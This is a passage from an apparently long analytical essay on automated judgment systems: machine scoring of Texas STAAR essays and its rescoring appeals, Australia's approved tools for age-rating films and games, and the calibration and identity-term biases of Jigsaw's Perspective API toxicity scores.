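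$$P(2) = P_1(0)P_2(2) + P_1(1)P_2(1) + P_1(2)P_2(0)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two models' probabilities. The engine awards the most likely total.

The most likely total may still be unlikely. Suppose that for conventions the first model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The totals then come out like this:

| Total for conventions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
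|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 17% | 39% | 33% | 9% |

The engine gives this invented essay a 2. If its probabilities are right, a pair of human readers would give the essay a higher total 42% of the time. An appeal would then have a good chance of success even though the engine had worked as its makers intended.

Officials stress that, unlike a chatbot, the engine does not learn from one answer to the next while it is scoring. Cambium does, however, refit it every season. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), the company took a random sample of that spring's answers, refitted the engine to the scores people had given them, and then rescored everything. If the human scorers became stricter from one year to the next, the engine would too, so comparing its scores with theirs would not reveal the change. The answers available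 for refitting were mostly ones on which two readers had agreed, so they contained less disagreement than a full sample would have.

### Which answers people read

People scored 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers in spring 2024 without seeing the engine's scores, and their scores replaced the engine's. About 9% of essays went to them at random, as a check. Others went because of something unusual, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or a large gap between two models' scores. The largest group, more than 16% of essays, went because the engine reported low confidence that its score would match a person's. Many of these answers lie on the border between two scores. People score all the Spanish-language tests.

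On the random sample, the engine's agreement with the human total, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 for ideas and from 0.81 to 0.88 for conventions. Averaged over the essay questions, its scores for Black, Latino and white students, for poorer students and for those still learning English were within 0.04 standard deviations of the human scores. E-rater had much larger gaps for some groups. The engine did far worse on the low-confidence essays, with kappas for ideas between 0.51 and 0.76, which is a good reason to send those essays to human scorers.

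### The zeros

The first computer-scored round, in December 2023, brought a sharp rise in essays scored zero. After spring 2024, the Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told NBC DFW that between 45% and 50% of the district's students, depending on grade level, were getting zeros.

An answer on these tests can get a zero because the student wrote nothing, wrote no more than eight words, or copied at least 80% of the answer from the passage or the instructions. In spring 2024 about 10% of essays, and nearly 16% of those in third grade, got an automatic zero for reasons like these. No person looked at them, although the Texas Education Agency's letter to districts that March, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), had said that answers flagged for such reasons went to human scorers.

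A real attempt can also earn a zero. The agency's example is an essay with a controlling idea but little development and no introduction or conclusion. Under the rubric, an essay that gets a zero for ideas also gets a zero for conventions, so a fluent essay with no spelling mistakes can get 0 out of 10.

The agency pointed out that many of the students who took the exam in December 2023 were retaking it. That is a fair explanation for the December results, but not for the spring results, because whole grades take the tests in spring. The new question types and rubric probably account for many zeros, but they were already in use in spring 2023, when people scored the answers. The timing therefore gave good reason to suspect that the scoring engine was a cause.

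The best evidence for the engine comes from the random sample of spring 2024, where people and the engine scored the same essays. The table shows how often each gave a zero for ideas, excluding the automatic zeros.

| Test | Human readers | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 27% | 26% |
| Grade 4 | 24% | 18% |
| Grade 5 | 47% | 38% |
| Grade 6 | 33% | 27% |
| Grade 7 | 21% | 20% |
| Grade 8 | 22% | 19% |
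| English I | 32% | 28% |
| English II | 23% | 21% |

Human scorers gave more zeros than the engine on every test, so hand-scoring these essays would have produced more zeros, at least with the same scorers and rubric. This difference doesn't explain why zeros rose after spring 2023. Students may have written worse, the new season's questions may have been harder, or the scorers may have been stricter.

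Districts had little chance to find out for themselves. Under the March letter, their testing coordinators could make an appointment to view the December essays that had scored zero, but at the appointment they could not discuss the scoring, ask about the rubric or request a rescore.

### The lawsuit over computer scoring

In 2024 a group of districts sued the education commissioner, Mike Morath, arguing, among other things, that computer scoring had compromised the tests' validity. An appeals court ruled against them on 3 July 2025. The Texas Tribune's *Dozens of Texas school districts press state to suspend new student data* notes that the court let the state release its ratings, as it had done in April for the 2023 ratings.

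The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes from the opinion. Chief Justice Scott Brister accepted the state's expert evidence on the scoring engine, including that of Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on a committee advising Texas on its tests. Ho attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The districts had also pointed to the many scores that rose when people rescored the answers. Brister replied that rescoring shows whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

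The reply is correct about any one essay. Two trained readers gave the same score for ideas on only 60% to 69% of the essays in the 2024 sample, so a second score will often differ from the first, whether a person or the engine gives it. But the state had already chosen to prefer human scores. It fits the engine to them, and it keeps the person's score when the two differ. By that standard, a consistent gap between the engine and human scorers would be a fault in the engine, so the court's argument works only if the gaps are scattered in both directions.

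### Rescoring in Dallas

Anyone who disputes a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The state charges $50 but waives the fee if the score changes, and a score can't go down. In 2024 Dallas submitted more than 4,600 answers for rescoring, and about 43% received higher scores. In 2025 it submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% received higher scores. "One time may be an outlier. I consider two times a pattern," Elizalde said. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores went up, and seven students moved from failing their English test to passing it.

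A fair number of scores would rise on any second reading, so these rates are less damning than they sound. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's total for ideas differed from the human total on between 41% and 51% of essays. The averages were close, so the engine's total must have been lower than the human total about as often as it was higher. On that basis, new human scores would raise the ideas total for around a fifth or a quarter of essays picked at random. Dallas did not pick its essays at random, so a rate of 35% would not be surprising even if the engine had no bias.

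Something probably went wrong with the third-grade scoring, whether in the engine, the original human scoring or both. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% of the scores rose. In nearly 40% of cases the gain was at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up, compared with 28% for all grades. The rule about zeros makes the size of the gains weaker evidence than it seems. If a rescore raises an essay from 0 to 1 for ideas, and its conventions also deserve a 1, doubling makes the total jump from 0 to 4. But the rule can't explain why so many scores rose.

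In Arlington, a quarter of the students in grades 3 to 8 whose rescores had come back by August 2025 received higher scores, but the agency told the district that a problem on its end would keep the new scores out of the school ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that after the district appealed, six of its schools gained a letter grade and 38 others improved by less.

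### The rescoring figures for 2026

Menchaca reported on 7 October 2026 that requests statewide to rescore written reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about twice as many as the year before. Of the answers whose scores were raised, computers had first graded 58% and people 42%.

It would be easy to read the 58% as evidence against the engine. But the engine scores about 75% of all answers, so its share of the corrections is smaller than its share of the work. Dividing one share by the other gives each scorer's rate of correction relative to the average:

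$$\text{machine: } \frac{0.58}{0.75} \approx 0.77 \qquad\qquad \text{human: } \frac{0.42}{0.25} = 1.68$$

If districts had spread their requests evenly over all answers, the state would have corrected machine scores a little less than half as often as human ones.

Districts did not spread their rescoring requests evenly. With $50 at stake, they had reason to choose answers that seemed underscored and students for whom a point or two would matter. One San Antonio district, North East, reviewed its scores and decided that requests wouldn't help, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's article. The answers that people score are also harder, because the engine sends them the ones it scores with low confidence. Human readers agree with each other much less on those answers too, so a second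 reader would change more of the scores even if the first had done a good job.

The missing figure is the number of requests that concerned machine-scored answers. The conclusion depends on it:

| Machine-scored share of requests | Machine scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 75% | 16% | 35% |

In the first row, the engine's scores do worse on review than human scores, and in the last they do much better. All three rows fit the published totals. The totals also show that a large share of the corrected scores originally came from human scorers, so dropping the engine would not end the appeals.

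The state's preferred statistic, that fewer than 0.5% of written reading answers changed score, is also a poor measure of error. Requests for rescoring amounted to only about 2% of the number of students tested, and nobody knows how many of the other scores would have risen if rescored.

Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to superintendents telling each other that the process exists. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin sees a problem of trust, saying educators increasingly disagree with the scores, whether a person or a computer gave them. Both could be right, but the fall in the success rate from 28% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 fits Matney's account a little better, since districts that are new to appeals, or appeal more freely, will send in weaker cases.

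### Automatic rescoring near the line

Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored some students' essays, without a request, when their total is within one point of the next performance level. House Bill 8 requires automatic rescoring by hand on certain reading tests from 2027–28. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026) announced the early start, beginning with the high school tests. A rival bill in the Texas House would have banned the use of AI to score written answers.

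Automatic rescoring helps families who would never have appealed. Ben Jones, a Dallas principal, doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 to have a test rescored. The district could take that risk for them, but if the state charged for every unsuccessful request in 2025, Dallas paid about $176,000.

The rule also makes the standard slightly more lenient. Suppose 1,000 students miss a level by one point, another 1,000 just reach it, and a new reading would raise a fifth of the essays and lower a fifth. Rescoring everybody would move about 200 students up and 200 down, while rescoring only those who fell short would move about 200 up and nobody down. The state has accepted more wrong passes in return for fewer wrong fails, which has much the same effect as lowering the pass mark a little. That may well be the better mistake when the penalty for failing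 is a year of remedial English. The rule still has a cutoff, and one district told the Tribune that it had used its rescoring requests for students two points short.

### What an appeal can correct

On appeal, a new reader checks whether the score followed the rubric, and may notice an argument that the engine or a tired first reader missed. But the new reader applies the same rubric, so an appeal can't change the 3-to-2 weighting of ideas over conventions or the rule that an essay with a zero for ideas also gets zero for conventions. A rescore therefore can't resolve the complaint of a teacher who thinks a fluent but undeveloped essay deserves some credit.

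The agency can change a scoring rule for everyone. In September 2026 it gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for short typed answers of a word or phrase, which the engine does not score. Content experts had reviewed answers that did not fit the original rules, and the agency's spokesperson gave the example of accepting "ferst" where the correct answer was "first". Nobody had to pay $50, and schools and districts whose ratings rose did not have to appeal. The agency, or the legislature above it, also has the power to change the criteria for essays. The districts can dispute how a scorer applied the rubric to a particular child's essay, and in 2026 they did so more than 64,000 times.

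## Automated age ratings for films and games in Australia

In Australia, a machine's age rating for a film or game is legally a decision of the Classification Board, the successor to a film censorship board founded in 1917. The rating stands unless the Board replaces it. Four programs can issue these ratings, and in the year to June 2025 they issued about 402,000. The Board itself made 821 decisions on applications in the same period.

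### A rating with the force of law

With some exceptions, nobody may sell or distribute a film or computer game in Australia until it has a rating. The usual ratings are G (general), PG (parental guidance), M (mature), MA 15+ and R 18+. A work rated RC (refused classification) can't legally be sold. Each rating comes with consumer advice, a short phrase such as "Mild themes and coarse language".

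The Classification Act of 1995 lists what the Classification Board must consider, starting with "the standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults". The list also includes a work's artistic merit and its likely audience (reprinted in Classification Board and Classification Review Board, 2025). Reasonable adults disagree about swearing, nudity and violence, so Parliament has written a contested standard into law.

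The law deals with the disagreement mainly through the choice of judges. Whoever appoints the Board must consider whether its members broadly represent the Australian community. In 2025 its five regular members included a former cinema manager, a valuer of fine art and a retired trainer of customs officers. A National Classification Code describes the ratings in broad terms, and separate guidelines for films, games and publications add detail. The federal, state and territory ministers responsible for classification must agree on them all.

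In September 2014 Parliament gave the federal minister the power to approve classification tools. An approved tool's decision counts as a decision of the Classification Board. The Board can revoke that decision if it would have given a different rating, or if it finds the consumer advice misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate. It must then replace the revoked decision with its own.

The Australian Government's *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) (Approval of Classification Tools) Guidelines 2014* (2014) set out what the minister must consider before approving a tool. The minister must consider how transparent the tool is, how well it can respond to changes in the rules and, if it has been used before, how many of its decisions the Board revoked. The minister must also consider whether its ratings would be broadly consistent with both Australian community standards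 and the Board's own decisions. The guidelines do not rank these two criteria, which would conflict if the Board and the public came to disagree.

### From content to a rating

Australian Classification's web page *What is a classification tool?* defines a tool as a questionnaire, computer program or other interface through which a person or an AI classifies content. Developers of mobile and online games use a tool run by the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). They answer questions about what their game contains and how strong that content is, and the tool works out a separate rating for each participating country. Netflix and Amazon each built a tool for their own streaming catalogues, and the company Spherex runs one for films its clients release.

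All four apply logic rules that are meant to reflect the national criteria. Under those criteria, the Board looks at six elements of a work: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. It judges the impact of each, from very mild to high, and every rating has a ceiling. Nothing in a PG film should have more than a mild impact, and nothing in an M film more than a moderate one. The simplest rule that fits these ceilings is

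$$\text{rating} = \max(\text{themes, violence, sex, language, drug use, nudity})$$

where each element stands for the lowest rating that its impact allows. A film with mild themes, moderate violence and strong coarse language would get an MA 15+ for its language, and cutting the violence would make no difference. An essay program that adds up weighted features lets good organisation make up for bad spelling. Under a maximum, an hour and a half of gentle comedy can't make up for one strong scene.

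This rule is easy to program, but it is hard to decide how much impact a scene has, because that depends on the scene's detail, tone and context. The Board's annual report describes *Mithde*, an Indian romance rated G in which five armed men threaten the hero's grandmother and he fights them for about a minute. The fight is a bloodless slow-motion montage that never shows two opponents in the same shot. A checklist that recorded only a fight with weapons might well have led to a higher rating. The people who supply the information for a rating may also have an interest in the result, since a developer who answers IARC's questions usually wants the game to reach a wide audience.

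### Tests of the Netflix tool

Netflix began sending its original programmes to the Board when it launched in Australia in 2015. In December 2016 it began a trial of its own tool, described in Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018). In the first phase the communications department audited 119 ratings, most of them chosen to test particular fixes, and Netflix kept adjusting the tool to bring its ratings closer to the Board's decisions. For the second phase, which ended in May 2018, the department picked 127 titles at random from 473 that the tool had recently rated. Trained assessors from the department watched them and recommended ratings, and the Board made the final decisions.

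The minister approved the tool for permanent use that October, and the department then tested it again. For Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019), the Board assessed 66 titles picked at random from the tool's 2,027 decisions in 2018. This time its members watched the titles themselves.

Both reports emphasise the share of decisions that were "broadly consistent" with the Board's, a phrase that the department and Netflix defined together. For a decision to qualify, the tool's rating had to be the same as the Board's, or one level higher if the case could be considered borderline. The consumer advice also had to come from an agreed list and describe something in the film. A rating lower than the Board's never qualified, on the grounds that it would not protect consumers adequately.

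| | Pilot, second phase | Monitoring, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles in random sample | 127 | 66 |
| Same rating as the Board | 117 (92%) | 49 (74%) |
| One level higher | 5 (4%) | 13 (20%) |
| One level lower | 5 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| "Broadly consistent" | 118 (93%) | 59 (89%) |

This definition favours strictness, whereas automatic rescoring in Texas favours leniency. Strictness may be the better bias in a system meant to protect children, but here it hid a change. The share of ratings identical to the Board's fell by 18 percentage points between the two samples, while the headline figure fell by only four. Requiring higher ratings to be borderline did not prevent this, because the requirement excluded only one of the 18 higher ratings in the two samples. In that case, the tool had warned of violence in a film that had none.

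The department suggested that the smaller sample might explain the fall in the headline figure, but chance would produce an 18-point fall between samples of these sizes only about once in a thousand times. Perhaps the tool had become stricter, or Netflix's newer titles were harder to rate. The Board may also have judged differently when its members watched everything, since in the pilot they had worked from the assessors' reports and could choose whether to view a film.

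The Board revoked 53 of the 66 decisions, or 80%, even though 89% were broadly consistent. In 36 cases it agreed with the rating and changed only the advice. Some of these changes are hard to explain. For both *Dukhtar* and *Papa the Great*, the tool gave an M with the advice "Violence Mature Themes", and the Board's version was "Mature themes and violence". According to the published list, the Board revoked the decision for *Dukhtar* but let the one for *Papa the Great* stand.

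The other 17 revocations changed the rating. The tool had given a David Attenborough nature series a PG for "Predatory Animal Behaviour", and the Board lowered it to G. The tool had given the film *First Match* an M, and the Board raised it to MA 15+ for strong coarse language and violence. The department recommended no change to the tool's approval because it thought viewers could still make an informed choice when the rating was right and only the wording of the advice differed. That seems fair, but it doesn't cover the quarter of titles where the rating was different.

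### Ratings and corrections in 2024–25

Amazon's tool joined the other three in September 2024. The annual report gives these figures for the year to June 2025:

| Tool | Decisions | Checked | Revoked | Rating raised | Rating lowered | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 1,892 | 300 | 1,649 |
| Netflix | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Spherex | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
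| Amazon | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The percentages are not error rates, because the Board did not choose the titles at random. For games, the checkers look for titles likely to be misrated, such as first-person shooters and games with gore or simulated gambling. For films, the Board makes a quick general check. It does a thorough check, the kind in the table, when a rating looks wrong or somebody has complained. A high rate of revocation among these titles may only mean that the checkers are good at finding mistakes. The figures also do not show that Amazon's tool is better than Netflix's, because the Board checked so few titles and chose them for different reasons. A new random sample, like the two from the Netflix tests, would settle both points.

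When the Board changed Netflix ratings, it mostly lowered them, as it had in 2018–19. With games, the checkers raised six ratings for every one they lowered. This could be because developers play down what is in their games, or because the checkers looked mainly at violent ones.

About 1% of the tools' decisions were checked. Departmental staff trained by the Board did nearly all the checks of games, and the Board itself made 171 checks across all four tools.

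The Board's other work has shrunk quickly. It made 821 decisions, 57% fewer than the year before. These included 632 ratings of films for cinemas, sale or hire, compared with more than 7,000 by the three film tools. The Board also made 119 ratings of games, compared with IARC's 394,619. Law changes in 2024 also contributed to the decline by letting people in the industry rate films and games after training and an exam. They made 2,958 decisions, which the Board can also revoke.

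### The Board as a stand-in for the public

Netflix tuned its tool to the Board's decisions, and the department then tested the tool against the Board's decisions. This makes sense if the Board knows what reasonable adults accept. The department's evidence for this was that few people complained about the Board or asked for a review of its decisions, and that community consultations brought generally positive feedback. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence, because viewers who think a rating is wrong may not know that they can complain, or may not bother. The same applies to the Netflix tool, about which the department received only two complaints during the whole pilot.

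Board members now rate fewer films, which gives them less chance to develop whatever feel for public standards that work provides. The Board had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time members in 2019–20 and 4.6 in 2024–25, and it used far fewer days of work from temporary members. Tool decisions legally count as the Board's, so software made more than 99% of the Board's decisions in 2024–25. A future tool trained on the public database would learn mostly from other tools' decisions unless these were separated from the members' own.

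The Board still exercises its own judgment. Its members apply the Code and guidelines when they watch the titles they check, and in 2018–19 they overruled the Netflix tool four times out of five. But comparing the Board's decisions with a tool's can't reveal a fault that they share.

The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025) presents the findings of a review of the guidelines, the first full update since 1995. The government hired the Social Research Centre, a survey organisation, and the design firm Mettlesome to carry out the review. According to the review, the current system often treats sex scenes as stronger if the people in them are not a man and a woman. The review gives no count of affected films, so it is hard to say how common this is. But if the Board does rate this way, a tool that copies it perfectly will have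 the same fault.

### What the public wants from ratings

In September 2025, the Social Research Centre surveyed 802 adults and 218 children aged 8 to 17. Most adults considered explicit warnings about sexual violence, self-harm and suicide extremely important. They cared less about warnings for drug use and nudity. Yet drug use and nudity are two of the six elements the Board assesses, while suicide falls under the broad heading of "themes", which also covers science fiction and fantasy.

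Consumer advice can already mention some of these subjects. In June 2026, the Netflix tool's advice for one M-rated title began with "References to sexual violence", according to Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions*. The survey therefore doesn't prove that the Board is giving films the wrong ratings. It measured which warnings people wanted. A better test would have had them rate a set of films and compared their ratings with the Board's and the tools'.

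Almost nine in ten people surveyed wanted an independent panel to classify content, and around half supported a role for industry. The review nevertheless proposes that companies classify their own content by default, with more use of automated tools, and that the Board step in only rarely. This proposal could fit the survey results if people mainly want an independent body to set the rules and check the results. But the survey apparently didn't distinguish setting the rules from applying them, so it provides little support for reducing the Board's role further.

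The review also proposes an advisory council of community members, arguing that government, industry and the Board are often out of touch with changing public feeling. The council would add opinions from outside the Board, but like the Board, it would be a small group speaking for everyone.

Another proposal is to rely more on evidence of harm and less on morality. Research could show how often a scene upsets ten-year-olds, but how much upset justifies a PG is a question of values. As long as the Act refers to morality and decency, new guidelines can't remove moral judgement from the process.

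The Department of Infrastructure invited comments on the proposals between March and May 2026. Its consultation page, *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*, notes that successive reviews had found that the scheme had fallen behind changing community standards. The library association ALIA's submission, *Update to modernise and harmonise the Classification Guidelines 2025*, strongly supports basing classification on evidence of harm instead of morality. The Classification Board (2026) replied that the public trusts the existing standards and that they need only minor amendments.

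The Board is defending its own work, but its point about trust is fair. More than half of the adults surveyed found the rating symbols very or extremely helpful when choosing something for the family to watch. People can rely on the symbols without agreeing with the Board about where PG ends and M begins. The Classification Board's *2025/26 Corporate Plan on a Page* (2025) lists "Misalignment with community expectations" among the Board's key risks.

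### The case for the tools

Without the tools, most of this material would probably have no Australian rating. At its 2024–25 pace, the Board would need nearly 490 years to get through one year of the tools' decisions. According to the annual report, the recent changes, including Amazon's tool, have brought a large amount of content into the system. For a parent choosing a phone game, a rating that follows the Board's standard imperfectly is likely to be more useful than none.

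The tools are also more uniform than a panel. The same answers to IARC's questionnaire always produce the same rating, whereas the Board's members sometimes split on a borderline film. The review mentions a concern in the industry, "whether factual or not", that results depend on who is on the Board. A tool also repeats its mistakes, so a rule that rates scenes of lions hunting too severely will affect every nature documentary that has them. But Netflix can correct such a rule once for all future titles, and in the meantime the Board can replace individual ratings without waiting for a complaint.

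Tools can also adapt quickly when the rules change, which the minister must consider under the approval guidelines. Since September 2024, games that sell loot boxes (packages of random rewards) must be rated at least M, and games with simulated gambling must be rated R 18+. IARC's R 18+ ratings rose from 1,944 to 7,501 that year and its M ratings rose by about a third, although the total number of ratings it issued grew by only 2%. The new rule is the most likely cause of most of the increase.

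Gambling was an easy case because a developer can say whether a game contains a casino. If the public came to think the Board was too relaxed about violence, the federal, state and territory ministers would all have to approve new guidelines, and the ones for films date from 2012. Somebody would then have to work out what should now count as "moderate" and rewrite the logic of four separate tools to match.

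## Perspective API and the measurement of toxic comments

Online comments have no authority equivalent to the Board that Australia's rating tools copy. For almost ten years, the closest thing to a common standard has been Perspective API, a free program from Jigsaw, a small Google unit. A website sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) dates the launch to February 2017. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

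*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. They cited a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had held back from posting after seeing someone harassed. Human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments, so Jigsaw set out to imitate them with a machine.

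Every site that used the main toxicity score got it from the same model, but each site chose its own threshold and what to do with the scores. El País warned people before they posted, other sites sorted comments for their moderators, and a site could also publish everything below a threshold without anyone reading it. Jigsaw advised against leaving the decision entirely to the program.

### The definition and the raters' instructions

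Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make you leave a discussion". The second part seems testable. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the evidence that toxic comments drive people away is mixed, and cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. That result is compatible with Jigsaw's definition, because a hostile exchange can keep onlookers reading while it drives away the person under attack. But the effect of a comment then depends on the reader, and the definition doesn't specify which reader "you" refers to.

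The labels came from crowdworkers, at least ten for each comment, who rated it on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic" without seeing the conversation around it. Their instructions differed from the public definition. They were to look for a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition has two conditions and a comment must meet both. Under the instructions either was enough, and "likely" had become "somewhat likely". Some invented comments show the difference:

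| Comment | Public definition | Raters' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A personal insult to another reader | Toxic | Toxic |
| A coarse joke about a referee, among fans who enjoy it | Not toxic | Toxic |
| A courteous lecture that its author has posted ten times | Not toxic | Toxic, if it might put someone off |

The model learned from the raters' judgments, so its scores followed their wider standard for toxicity, even though the published explanation of the scores gave a narrower one.

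The raters' identity mattered too. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists one of its own studies as finding that raters' identities make a statistically significant difference to how they label comments about identity. As with essay readers, a different panel would have produced a different standard. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders can't tell whose judgments the main score averages.

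A second group of models was trained on 16 million comments that New York Times staff had moderated since 2007, which the newspaper gave to Jigsaw. One of these models predicts whether a Times moderator would reject a comment. Bassey Etim, the Times's former community editor, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators' tags were imperfect because nobody had designed them for this purpose, and that most rejected comments were tagged "inflammatory". Other news sites later used the model to encourage better discussion, and in doing so adopted the Times's house rules as its moderators had applied them.

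### How a comment becomes a score

The early production models turned each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. A neural network processed the lists in order and learned to reproduce the raters' labels. A later version processed characters instead of words, which helped with emoji and comments that mix languages. Both versions scored each text without its context, so the same sentence got the same score in a support group and in a fight. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's documentation never mentioned this limit.

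Perspective API's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, explained that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Researchers accepted this interpretation without question. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) likewise explains that a score of 0.7 means that 7 out of 10 people would find a comment toxic.

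A score may not match the probability that a comment is toxic on a typical website. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's technical documentation, report that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic. On most websites, a far smaller share of comments is toxic. Suppose that a balanced set has 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and that 100 of the 2,000 score about 0.7. If 0.7 is the correct probability for this set, 70 of those 100 are toxic and 30 are harmless. So 7% of the toxic comments in the set and 3% of the harmless ones get this score.

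Now take a website with 2,000 comments, of which 5% are toxic. It has 100 toxic comments, and 7% of them is 7. It has 1,900 harmless comments, and 3% of them is 57. Of the 64 comments that score about 0.7, only 7 are toxic, which is 11%. In general, for a score $s$ and a website where a share $b$ of comments is toxic, the probability is

$$p = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-s)(1-b)}$$

| Score | Half of comments toxic | 20% toxic | 5% toxic |
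|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 37% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 69% | 32% |

A moderator of the website in the last column who removes every comment scoring above 0.7 will remove many harmless ones, even if the program works exactly as its makers intended. The calculation is simplified in that it assumes the website's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the balanced set, and that every comment is either toxic or not.

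In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found that Perspective scores for a sample of tweets were much higher than the share of annotators who called the tweets toxic. They collected tweets addressed to candidates in the 2017 British general election and drew 1,000 of them evenly from the whole range of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators then labelled the tweets using Jigsaw's public definition. The average score in such a sample is about 0.5, so if the scores were shares of readers, a typical annotator should have found about 500 toxic tweets. The five annotators each found between 12 and 103. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that most of the annotators would call the tweet toxic.

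The rarity of toxic tweets probably explains part of the gap, and the annotators' use of the narrower public definition may explain another part. The range from 12 to 103 is surprisingly wide for five people of similar age and education who had trained for weeks and read the same one-sentence definition of toxicity.

Perspective was much better at ranking tweets. Given one tweet that the majority called toxic and one that it didn't, Perspective scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time, which is what a moderator needs to read the worst comments first. Vidgen and colleagues understood that Jigsaw had adjusted the scores mainly so that a cut-off of 0.8 would remain useful whenever it updated the model. The scores don't have to be probabilities for that purpose, but they do for a researcher who wants to count abuse. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets with scores above 0.7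 and two above 0.8, so the measured amount of abuse differs by a factor of five depending on the cut-off, and many studies never explain which one they chose.

### Identity terms, dialects and languages

Jigsaw itself published the best-known fault in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which reported that early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The cause was the training data, about 128,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About one comment in ten was toxic, so on these rounded figures more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the model learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

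Jigsaw showed in a slide presentation that an uncorrected model gave a toxicity score of 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* reports that in August 2017 Perspective gave "I am a white woman" a score of 0.77 and "I am a black woman" 0.85.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity terms harmlessly to the model's training data. On a test made of template sentences with different identity terms, the model's score for ranking toxic sentences above harmless ones rose from 0.952 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect, and its general performance hardly changed. The repair covered only the 51 identity terms on the researchers' list. Rieder and Skop note that these terms related to ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but not class.

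Rating "I am a gay man" as toxic was an error by any standard, but African American English is a harder case. Hartmann and colleagues list it, along with reclaimed slurs, among the kinds of writing that Perspective flagged too often. The model may have misclassified the dialect, or it may have accurately reproduced the judgments of raters who heard rudeness where the dialect's speakers would hear none. Outsiders could measure the disparity, but they couldn't find its source without records of who the raters were.

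Perspective also had trouble with comments that quote abuse to condemn it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes an outside test in which Perspective classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of such comments correctly.

Perspective's errors across languages and countries went in both directions, so an Indian user could get away with real abuse and get into trouble for naming a neighbour's ethnic group. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) put a strong insult into a short English sentence, which scored 0.97. When they replaced the insult with a rough Hindi equivalent, the score fell to 0.10. Indians often use the Hindi word when they write in English, so this was a fair test of the English model, although it shows little about text wholly in Hindi.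 "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

Ghosh and colleagues then searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that might cause such mistakes, and asked people in each country how offensive the words were. Even this careful audit started from the researchers' own ideas of what is offensive. The raters' answers mostly matched those ideas, but in Nigeria raters found a group of words the researchers had considered harmless, including "feminist" and "africans", more offensive than a group the researchers had expected to be worse.

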